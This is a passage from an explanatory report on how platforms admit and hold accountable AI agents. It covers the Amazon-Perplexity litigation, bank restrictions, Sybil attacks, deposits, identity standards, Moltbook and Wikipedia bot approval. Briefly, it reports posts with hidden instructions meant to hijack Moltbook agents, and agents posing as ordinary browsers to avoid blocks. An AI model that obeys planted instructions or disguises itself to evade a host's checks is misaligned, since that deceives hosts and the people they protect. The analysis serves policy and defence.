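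In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. If the company continues after a formal demand to stop, its access is unauthorised. This ruling favoured Amazon in its case against Perplexity, though Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied it to AI agents before Judge Maxine Chesney did so in that case. On 9 March 2026 she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision, that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained. A week later the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping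 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously cancelled the injunction. They held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not count as accessing them either, because the law applies to persons and the judges regarded the assistant as a tool. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that this reasoning also distinguished the case from the one in 2016.

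Another reason was that the anti-hacking law is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access had been illegal, its users might have committed a crime by helping it shop in their own accounts. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm too abstract. HaystackID reports that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks Amazon claimed.

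The decision did not settle whether a user's permission is enough. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that the court asked who had accessed Amazon's computers rather than whether Perplexity had authorisation. The judges said they were not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, and a footnote left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) names other claims a host might still bring, including trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here the servers) and tortious interference, which can cover inducing customers to break their contracts.

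Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. Whether an agent's access is legal may therefore depend on where its software runs. Two agents could make the same purchases at the same speed, one through a customer's laptop and the other from a data centre, and only the second might break the anti-hacking law. Where the software runs is a poor guide for a host deciding which agents to exclude, because both agents place the same load on the servers and the same burden on sellers.

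The ruling may also shift the risk to users. HaystackID cites the writer Mike Masnick, who warned that platforms might pursue the people who send agents, much as the recording industry sued its customers. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's analysis, questions whether makers of such software escape liability. He cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by routing their purchases through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Courts may have to decide how much continuing help makes the supplier responsible.

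On 10 September, the full Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This could matter a good deal if true, because the August decision depended on what those servers do.

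### Amazon's ban on Muse

The evening before filing the new complaint, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse could shop. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions they had agreed to. Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

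Amazon also objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said at launch that passwords go into secure storage and that Muse cannot see them. Both statements could be true, because a system can store a password and use it without showing it to the AI model. Customers would still have to trust Meta's storage, and Amazon would have to deal with any theft of passwords from it.

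Muse also differs from Comet in that it runs in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly, the reasoning that protected Perplexity may not protect Meta.

### The banks' restrictions

Mistakes at a bank can cost more than mistakes at a shop and are often harder to reverse. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, citing the news site Axios, reported that major US banks had detected AI agents in customers' accounts, some of them trying to make transactions. Banks including Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were changing their terms of service and blocking agents.

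A customer can let an agent into an account by giving it the password, but many banks require customers to keep control of their accounts and not share them. Executives feared that an agent might spend or transfer money without explicit instructions. The banks also found it hard to tell whether they were dealing with an agent or a person, and whether an agent was following its customer's instructions.

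A bank has more reason than a shop to worry about who pays when something goes wrong. Digital Transactions (2026), a payments magazine, describes a case in which a customer authorises an agent, an attacker takes control of it, and the bank approves a payment because the login looks normal. There is no established way to divide the loss among the customer, the agent's provider and the bank. A bank that expects to bear much of the loss has good reason to refuse customers' agents, even if most would behave well.

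A bank can block agents from logging in as the customer and still let them read account data. Many US banks let customers share their balances and transactions with budgeting apps through intermediaries such as Plaid. Once the customer approves the connection, the app can receive the data without holding the password. An agent with this access could find a forgotten subscription and leave the customer to cancel it. The same boundary appears in the marketplace table, where reading past orders needs only the customer's permission but moving a balance also needs the host's. American Banker quotes one expert who urged banks to go further and route agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. Agents could then make some payments, and the bank would know which payments were theirs.

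Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025) reports the consultancy's forecast that banks could lose that much if they fail to adapt to customers' use of AI, largely because agents would move savings out of accounts that pay little interest. Customers would gain from this, so the lost profit is no reason to protect the bank. The risk to stability is a better reason, because agents that run on the same model might move many customers' savings in the same hour, and a bank could struggle to pay out so much at once. Limiting how fast agents can move money would reduce this risk while still letting customers move their savings.

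### Agents that ordinary defences stop

Some sites block agents that their owners never decided to exclude. For years, websites have used puzzles, request limits and browser checks to stop people who copy prices or test stolen passwords. These defences detect automation, so they can block an agent even when the host does not object to it.

Whether an agent gets in is weak evidence of whether the host wants it there. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 automated visits, 900 from criminals and 100 from customers' agents that it would gladly serve. A filter that blocks 95% of automated visits, regardless of purpose, stops 855 of the criminals' visits and 95 of those from customers' agents. The shop may never notice the mistake, because its records show only 950 blocked bots. Amazon, by contrast, deliberately refuses agents through its robots.txt entries, but these don't physically stop any of them.

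A host could make an exception for an agent that reliably identified itself. But identification also makes an agent easier to ban, so an operator that expects a refusal has reason to pass its agent off as an ordinary browser. If the host discovers this, it has another reason to distrust the operator. Demanding disclosure and then refusing every agent that complies will mostly encourage operators to hide their agents. Publishing conditions that an honest agent can meet would give operators a reason to disclose them.

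### Hosts with agents of their own

Amazon decides which shopping agents may enter its store and also runs its own. In May 2026 it replaced its shopping chatbot, Rufus, with Alexa for Shopping, which, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), appears in the search bar by default. Amazon has also tested Buy for Me, an agent that can buy goods from other retailers while the customer stays in Amazon's app. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* discusses these products alongside Amazon's restrictions on outside agents, but also reports signs that Amazon may work with some of those agents in future.

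Perplexity accused Amazon of unfair competition in court, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle competitors, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon has money at stake, because an agent looking for the cheapest suitable product may ignore sponsored ones. Advertising brought in $68 billion for Amazon in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to the interests on Perplexity's side when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

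Amazon's security concerns could be valid despite its commercial motive, but a host with such a motive should have to say which resource an excluded agent would damage. An agent that ignores advertisements doesn't reduce what is available to other shoppers, so advertising revenue is not a common-pool resource. Amazon could reply that advertising helps pay for the servers and that these agents are free-riding, but charging them a fee would address that complaint without a ban.

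Another way to test a host's motive is to compare its rules for outside agents with the rules for its own. If Amazon's assistant may read a customer's order history, security alone cannot justify a permanent ban on outside agents doing the same, though it could justify requiring equally good protection. Likewise, if Amazon believes that a shop should be able to refuse outside agents, other retailers should be able to refuse Amazon's Buy for Me agent.

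Companies that make agents have commercial motives too. Perplexity and Meta want people to start their shopping with them, and a court victory for "user choice" would help. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) and others with nothing to sell took the same side, telling the appeals court that liability for automated tools would discourage public-interest journalism and research. For example, a journalist might use such a tool to check whether a site shows different prices to different customers, and the site's owner would have an incentive to forbid it.

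### An owner's boundary and a community's

Amazon's boundary meets Ostrom's first principle in one respect, because a published rule can make clear which agents may enter. But it differs greatly from the boundaries in her cases in who sets it. The fishers of Alanya listed who was eligible themselves, and each of them lost something if the list was too long or if their neighbours thought it unfair. Many of the drawbacks of Amazon's rule on agents fall on its customers and sellers, who had no vote on it. Amazon also oversees the people who watch for agents.

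Across the field studies, Cox and colleagues found more success where users could take part in changing the rules. Their strong result for user boundaries came from the same cases, in which communities often governed themselves. That result suggests that a host should know whom it admits, but it is much weaker evidence that a single owner will choose the right people to keep out.

Community control would not make a boundary fair to outsiders. Some Swiss villages, for example, limited their poorer residents' rights to the forest. Not every private site needs a vote, either. If a small shop bans agents, its customers can easily buy elsewhere, so a bad rule loses the owner sales. That pressure is weaker on a marketplace that sellers cannot afford to leave.

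Some hosts are closer to Ostrom's communities. Wikipedia's editors approve bots, and the members of a credit union, a customer-owned bank, elect its board. If credit union members voted to let agents read accounts but not make payments, they would be limiting their own agents as well as other people's. A company in Amazon's position could adopt part of this arrangement by letting sellers and customers help write the conditions for agents and applying them to its own agents.

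## Tying each agent to someone who answers for it

A credit union that lets its members' agents read accounts knows whom to call when an agent misbehaves, because every agent connects through a member's account. The host of an open forum may know only a username. It can close the account, but some operators can open another within a minute and return under a new name, which the technical literature calls whitewashing. Warnings and bans work only if the operator loses something by abandoning the old name.

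When new names are easy to get, it is also easy for one agent to pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such an attack can fake a consensus, distort ratings or overwhelm any process that counts agents. If a marketplace lets each agent reserve one concert ticket, an operator with 500 accounts can reserve 500 tickets.

### Telling two strangers apart

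In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer on a network can tell that two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. A digital signature can show that two messages came from the same identity, but it cannot establish that two identities are separate parties, because one party can create as many signing keys as it likes.

Without an authority that everyone trusts, a host can test strangers itself or rely on existing members to vouch for them. A direct test sets a task that one party could not do twice at the same time, such as a puzzle that occupies an ordinary computer for a minute. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ρ identities. If the host makes the puzzle easy enough for a student's laptop, a company with 1,000 times the computing power can pass as 1,000 students. The host must also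 test everybody at once, or an attacker can reuse the same computer to pass under one name after another, without limit.

Vouching fails in a similar way. Suppose a forum admits any newcomer for whom three members vouch. An operator who gets three accounts admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Honest members can also be fooled if they test newcomers at different times. With 300 honest members, a single attacker could present a different name to each group of three and collect 100 accepted identities.

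Douceur concluded that without a central authority a Sybil attack is always possible, except under assumptions that no large system meets. The authority may be easy to overlook. A site that allows one account per internet address, for example, relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. The Japanese villages relied on their registers of households. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for making sure each party gets only one identity. In practice somebody has to check people by hand or in person, and find and cancel stolen identities.

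AI has further weakened the cheap tests that websites use to stop bots. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that solves every challenge in one widely used version of reCAPTCHA, a picture puzzle, in no more attempts than a person needs.

### The price of free names

Communities can keep some cooperation going even when anyone can easily take a new name, but this leaves newcomers worse off. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a game in which players meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everybody can see the full history of every name.

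When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails if players can change names freely, because a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer and find everyone willing to cooperate again. Friedman and Resnick found a convention that prevents this, in which established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record of their own. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again, which cancels the gain from cheating.

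Honest newcomers get the same poor treatment as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart. If a share α of the players leaves in each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), apart from small losses through mistakes. When a tenth leave, it is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable convention does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. A community that wants to treat newcomers well therefore has to make names harder to replace.

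The 5% loss falls on each player at the start, and players in this example have time to recover it because they stay for ten rounds on average. An agent that exists for a single task has no later rounds in which to recover the loss. The proof also covers only populations in which fewer than 30% of players leave each round, so it may not apply to a marketplace full of short-lived agents.

Charging for names lets a community trust newcomers from the start, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating once, so only a fee of at least 100 would deter them from cheating and buying a new name. A poor player can expect to earn about 10 from the whole game and would never pay 100 to join.

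### When expulsion deters

A host can work out whether the threat of expulsion is enough. Suppose an operator gains g if its agent breaks a rule, and the host detects the violation with probability p. The host then expels the agent and keeps D, any deposit the operator has paid. The operator can stay out and lose V, the value of continued membership, or return under a new name at a cost of k. It will choose whichever costs less, so expulsion itself costs it the smaller of V and k, written min(V, k). The threat deters the violation if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

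p × (D + min(V, k)) ≥ g

In a hypothetical marketplace, a seller will pay an operator $50 for a batch of fake reviews, and the host catches a quarter of such batches. A banned operator would come back, because membership is worth several hundred dollars and returning costs only $32. That covers a new phone number and the business lost during probation, when a newcomer has limited rights. With no deposit, the expected loss is 0.25 × $32 = $8, so the operator gains $42 on average. Better detection alone can't solve this, because even an operator certain to be caught would lose $32 and keep the $50.

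A deposit of $170 raises the expected loss to 0.25 × ($170 + $32) = $50.50, which is just enough. The smallest deposit that works is g/p − min(V, k), or $168. If the host caught only one batch in eight, the smallest deposit would be $368. Honest operators therefore have to deposit more when the host monitors badly.

The host could instead make it harder to return. Without a deposit, k would have to rise to $200, and this would work only if membership were worth at least $200 to the operator. An operator who values membership at $20 will leave, however hard it is to come back. Many operators can send their agents to another marketplace, so V will often be small and most of the deterrence will have to come from the deposit.

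The formula treats each violation separately. An agent that posts ten batches before anyone checks has earned $500 and still risks only one deposit. An operator with 100 accounts loses only those the host catches, unless the host can tell that they belong together. An operator who can withdraw the deposit before the host discovers the violation does not risk losing it. But lawsuits and bans elsewhere would add to the expected loss.

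The calculation also assumes that somebody decided to break the rule, but an agent may break it by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it. A deposit can't deter these violations, though it does give the operator a reason to test and secure the agent.

Deposits burden honest operators even if they eventually get the money back. At 10% interest, a $170 deposit costs $17 a year. A company with 1,000 agents would tie up $170,000, and a student with one agent might not have $170 to spare. If the host wrongly expels 2% of honest agents, each also faces an expected loss of 0.02 × $202, or about $4. Friedman and Resnick point out that somebody has to decide when an operator forfeits the deposit. An entry fee requires no such decision. A host that makes these decisions and keeps the forfeited deposits would profit whenever it ruled against an operator.

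### What each method proves

A deposit can work without anyone knowing who paid it, but a host that wants to recover larger losses or link several accounts needs to know more about who is behind an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between identity binding and agent IDs. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links an agent to them, as a licence plate links a car to its owner, so that a host can hold someone responsible. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, so that a host can stop a faulty copy without stopping the operator's others.

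*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) compares an ID for a single chat session to the registration of a particular Boeing 747, rather than the model as a whole. It considers these IDs most worthwhile where an AI system can have a large effect, for instance by moving money. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an "agent card" with more information about the system.

Hosts can use several kinds of evidence, which prove different things.

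| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API key, a secret code that software sends with each request | The sender has the account's key | Who the sender is, and whether someone copied the key |
| A person's public claim to own the agent | Someone controls the social media account that made the claim | Whether that account belongs to a real person, and how many others they have |
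| Signed web request | The holder of a particular signing key sent the request | Who holds the key, unless a trusted register lists them, and whether a customer approved the task |
| Delegation credential | A user or company gave the agent certain powers | Whether the agent will use them as intended |
| Deposit | Someone has put money at risk | Who paid, and what other accounts they have |
| Record of the model used | Which model the operator or provider says the agent runs on | Whether the agent really runs on it, and how it will behave |

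API keys are common because they are simple. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. If five agents share a key and one misbehaves, the host can't tell which, and cancelling the key stops all five. Chan and colleagues add that a key belongs to one service, so it can't show that the same agent has caused trouble on two different sites.

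A signed request is harder to copy. The operator signs each request with a secret key that never leaves its own computers, and the host checks the signature against a matching public key. Porcelli describes one such method, Web Bot Auth, as identifying the machine. A signature would stop a stranger from impersonating a well-known company's agent, but an agent could still leave out the signature and pose as an ordinary browser, as Amazon says Comet did.

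Delegation credentials show on whose behalf an agent acts. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with Google" buttons, lets a user give software limited access without handing over a password. Otsuka and colleagues find that it works well for a single step, such as a traveller authorising a booking agent, but less well when the booking agent passes the hotel search to a second agent and that one calls a third. Each step should narrow the permissions so that no later agent can do more than the traveller allowed, but there is no deployed standard for checking the whole chain.

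Payment companies have made more progress with single purchases. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an authorisation tied to the contents of one transaction. Visa has a protocol that identifies agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout. A signed authorisation can help settle whether a customer approved a purchase. The system must also prevent anyone from using the same authorisation twice, a problem that later work on Google's protocol addresses.

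Records of the model matter because an operator can switch an account with a good history to a new model. The closest thing a model has to an identity document is its model card, in which the developer describes its training, intended uses and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card doesn't prove that the agent runs on the model it describes. Even perfect proof would reveal little about how the agent will behave, because the same model can behave differently under different instructions and even under identical ones.

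A host could ask an outside body to certify agents, but certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. Sites that struggled to win trust in other ways may have had the most reason to seek a certificate.

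### Standards and proposals in late 2026

In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards and guidelines and found none that covered an agent's identity from registration to accountability. The most mature, SPIFFE, gives each running program a short-lived certificate. The certificate can show that a trusted program sent a message, but not what the program will do next. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, combined several existing methods, but its security sections were unfinished. The US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper with no instructions for implementing it.

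Work on agent identity was still fragmented in autumn 2026. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) lists proposals for an agent version of OAuth, a registry of agent identities and a directory of agent names, along with identity products from Amazon and Google. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (October 2026) reports that companies increasingly issue agent identifiers in their own formats. A host may therefore be unable to read another company's identifiers. The paper also separates identity from reliability, since a host can know exactly who runs an agent without knowing whether the agent works.

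Some developers hope to do without a central issuer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours decentralised identifiers, which software generates so that no two agents anywhere have the same one. But one operator can still generate a million identifiers, which is the problem Douceur described.

ERC-8004 is a large registry that lets anyone register an agent on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its first months on three blockchains, where operators had registered more than 170,000 agents by mid-May 2026. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the agents on the three blockchains had a valid registration file that named at least one service. On Ethereum, the oldest of the three, 1% of the owners' accounts held 58.5% of the agents. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a buyer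 could acquire a good record without earning it.

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it checks only account addresses, so an owner can open a second account and rate the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues found that faking or ruining an agent's reputation typically cost less than six cents. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as apparent Sybils, though some flags may be wrong because they are based on patterns of coordinated activity. Removing the flagged reviews left most of the rated agents on two of the blockchains with no valid reviews.

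The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged in November 2025 that it was too early to say whether identity systems for agents would work on a large scale. The registry's first months provide evidence against relying on free names, but little about systems that verify operators.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, used API keys and public claims of ownership. According to MorphLLM's *Moltbook* (2026), an agent read a file of instructions, received a verification code, posted the code on X and got an API key. Under Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), a person could claim an agent by logging in through X, with a limit of one agent per X account. But *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional, so some agents may have had no known owner.

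Moltbook soon advertised 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found only about 17,000 human owners in Moltbook's database, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how fast anyone could register more. That average may be inflated, because *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had his agent register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included all of them, the other 500,000 agents would average about 29 per owner. Far fewer agents were active on the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counted 55,932 that posted or commented over two weeks.

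People could also post as agents. Wiz found that anyone could do so with an ordinary web request, because the site had no way to check whether an agent or a person had sent it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past the verification to send spam and posts with hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents. Even when an agent wrote the post, its owner had usually set its personality, beliefs and posting rules.

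Li tried to distinguish agents that ran on their own from those that people were prompting. Many Moltbook agents used OpenClaw, software that woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. Evenly spaced posts therefore suggest that an agent was following its schedule, and uneven ones suggest that a person stepped in. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly, and the rest fell in between. This method can misclassify accounts, since a person can use a script to post on schedule and a technical fault can make an agent post irregularly. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened, although their operators could have returned under other names.

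The weakest point was Moltbook's database. Wiz found a key to it in code that the website sent to every visitor, and Moltbook had not restricted what the key could be used for. Anyone who found it could edit any post and read 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages, some of which contained keys for other services. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of hearing from Wiz on 31 January, then reset every agent's key. The site was down for about 44 hours.

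While the database was open, an API key was almost no evidence of who had written a post. If an agent had published a scam, its owner could have blamed an intruder, and an innocent owner could not have proved their innocence. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, warns that an operator can create or take over a fleet of agents and then deny owning them. Banning accounts would have deterred nobody, even if the host had caught every violation, because registration was free and almost instant, making k close to zero.

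Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Within days, Moltbook had new terms. The January version had made agents responsible for what they posted and owners responsible for monitoring them. Because an agent has no money or legal standing, a person injured by a post had nobody to hold responsible for the post itself. The new terms make users fully responsible for their agents' actions, Digital Today reports, and AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes them as covering agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise".

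This settles who should answer for an agent but not how to find them. A better link between agents and their owners would matter more than the wording. Claw Times, an anonymous website, reports that Moltbook also cancelled all older API keys and required owners to verify that they were human before their agents could return. If that is accurate, returning under a new name may have become harder, unless the same person can pass the check twice.

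### Privacy and small operators

The leak of 35,000 email addresses shows the risk of collecting owners' details. *Form Without Function* (2026) notes that Moltbook combined personal data about owners with working credentials for their agents, so a thief could learn who someone was and take over their agent. Chan and colleagues warn that identity checks could also expose whistleblowers, and that a log of an agent's activity could help attackers choose targets. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity and reveal it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

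A host may not need a person's real name to hold them accountable. Ford and Strauss argue that accountability online usually fails because people can throw away their identities, not because they are anonymous. Friedman and Resnick proposed once-in-a-lifetime identifiers as a remedy. An intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per community and keeps their real name secret. Someone who is banned can't get a second pseudonym in that community, and people in other communities can't link a person's pseudonyms.

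Porcelli's proposal would use the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. A person uses their wallet to prove to an issuer that they hold a state identity document. The issuer returns a limited number of digital tokens, signed in a way that stops it from recognising them later. The person's browser uses up one token at each website, and the token shows only that somebody with an identity document vouches for the visitor. People could let their agents use some of their tokens.

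This privacy protection weakens sanctions because the website can't tell that a returning visitor is the one it expelled last week. It can limit how many visitors one person sends but can't keep a particular person out. A separate pseudonym for each site would solve this until the pseudonym expired, but Porcelli says the technology is not ready to deploy. People could also rent out their tokens, as users of Idena, an earlier system that tested whether its members were human, rented out their keys.

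Any such scheme excludes people who lack the required document, and one built on EU wallets would exclude most of the world's population. Deposits exclude people without spare money. A university could post one deposit for all its students' agents, which would give it a reason to watch them, much as Japanese households answered for their members. A host could also require a smaller deposit when less is at stake. In the marketplace example, expulsion alone deters violations worth up to $8. If the host limits a new agent's rights so it can't gain more than $8 before someone checks its work, a student can start without a deposit, and only operators who want higher limits need to deposit $170.

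## Choosing an admission procedure

A host that can trace an agent to its operator still has to decide whether to let the agent in. It can use one of six procedures or combine several. With open registration, anyone who signs up gets in. With prior approval, somebody reads each application and decides. With an entry test, the host gives every applicant the same tasks and admits those that pass. With vouching, existing members recommend newcomers. With probation, newcomers start with few rights and gain more as they build a record. The sixth procedure is to ask newcomers to do useful work first, such as reviewing what others have contributed.

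| Procedure | Cost to the host | Cost to an honest newcomer | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Nothing at entry, but all the checking comes later | None | Everyone, including operators the host has just expelled |
| Prior approval | Reviewers' time on every application | Delay, paperwork and possible refusal | Agents that do something other than what the operator described |
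| Entry test | Writing the test and keeping it secret or up to date | A risk of wrongful rejection | Harmful agents that do well on tests |
| Vouching | Little, because members do the checking | Finding a member to recommend it | Friends of a careless or dishonest member |
| Probation | Checking newcomers' early work | Limited rights for a time | Agents that behave until probation ends |
| Work before entry | Judging whether the work is any good | Effort before any benefit | Agents that do careless work or trade favours |

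Open registration worked in the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, where enforcement was good and nobody could return under another name. A host has more reason to check agents before admitting them when their operators can return under new names.

### An entry test in numbers

Suppose 10,000 agents apply to a marketplace and 2% of them are harmful. The marketplace's test catches 90% of the harmful agents and rejects 5% of the honest ones.

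| | Harmful | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Admitted | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The test reduces the share of harmful agents from 2% of applicants to about 0.2% of members. But nearly three quarters of the agents it rejects are honest, because far more honest agents apply than harmful ones. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an agent is harmful, and the marketplace should not share its list of failures with other sites as a blacklist. If 20% of the applicants were harmful, the same test would reject 1,800 harmful agents and 400 honest ones, so a rejection would be much stronger evidence of harm.

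The test turns away about 2.7 honest agents for every harmful one it stops. Ignoring the cost of running it, the test is worth having only if a harmful agent does more than about 2.7 times as much damage as an honest agent does good. This is likely if agents can move money, but doubtful if they can only read listings.

The 490 rejected honest agents need some way to appeal. If all 670 rejected operators appealed and each case took a person half an hour, the appeals would take 335 hours. A free second attempt at the test would take less staff time. If the test's mistakes are random, it will wrongly reject only about 25 of the 490 again, but it will also admit 18 of the 180 harmful agents, which nearly doubles the number that get in. Further attempts make this worse, since a harmful agent that can take the test seven times has a 52% chance of passing at least once. A limit on attempts doesn't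 help if the operator can apply again under a new name.

Many mistakes will be systematic. A test might fail every agent that writes its answers in an unusual format, however many times the agent retries. A person who hears an appeal can notice the flaw. Because many agents run on the same few models, one such flaw could account for most of the 490 rejections, and one successful appeal could get all the affected agents admitted.

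Probation deals with the 20 harmful agents that passed. Suppose the marketplace checks ten randomly chosen actions by each new member. If a harmful agent breaks a rule in one action out of ten, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the checks would find about 13 of the 20. If it breaks a rule in one action out of a hundred, they would find about two. At three minutes a check, ten checks on each of 9,330 members would take 4,665 hours, far more than the appeals would take. A marketplace short of reviewers could check only the members that ask for wider rights and limit the rest to rights that can't do much harm.

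Probation for agents also needs different rules from probation for people. An agent that acts once a minute can complete 50 actions in under an hour, before anyone has checked them, so only checked actions should count. A waiting period is a weaker deterrent for agents than for people. A human troublemaker may get bored and give up during thirty days of good behaviour, but an operator can leave 1,000 accounts waiting at almost no cost.

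A pass applies to the particular model, instructions and tools that were tested. If the operator replaces the model, the host has no test result for the new agent. New instructions can matter just as much. An agent that passed while repairing broken links may behave quite differently once its operator tells it to promote a shop. Hosts therefore have good reason to let a pass lapse after such a change.

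But repeated tests also wrongly reject more honest agents. If an operator updates its agent every month and each update requires a new test with a 5% risk of wrongful rejection, an honest agent has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of passing every test in a year. A host could reduce the harm by returning an agent that fails a retest to probation instead of expelling it. It could also ignore small corrections and retest only after a change of model or purpose. Either rule relies on the operator to report changes, since the host usually can't see them.

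### Bot approval on Wikipedia

The English Wikipedia combines prior approval with a short probation. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator files a public request that describes the task, whether the bot will run by itself, and how often and how fast it will edit. The request should link to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. Operators should be editors in good standing with experience of similar work. According to Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator*, there is no fixed minimum amount of experience, but volunteers close some requests early because the operator does not yet know the site's norms.

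The Bot Approvals Group is made up of volunteers with technical skills whom the community has chosen. It usually allows a short trial, during which the bot edits slowly enough for others to check its work and the operator reviews its edits and fixes any mistakes. Anyone may comment on the results. The group then approves the task, declines it or extends the trial. An approved bot has its own account, whose page must identify the operator, and normally makes no more than 20 edits a minute.

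Each approval covers a particular task. An operator may fix small faults freely but should discuss larger changes, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. Approval also lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval. Wikipedia's blocking policy allows this without a warning, and such blocks are usually indefinite.

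The procedure suits programs that do one narrow thing. The bot policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from even correcting spelling, because their operators can't foresee every case in which a change would be wrong. The approval group was not set up to judge an agent that chooses its own subjects and writes whole articles.

### TomWikiAssist

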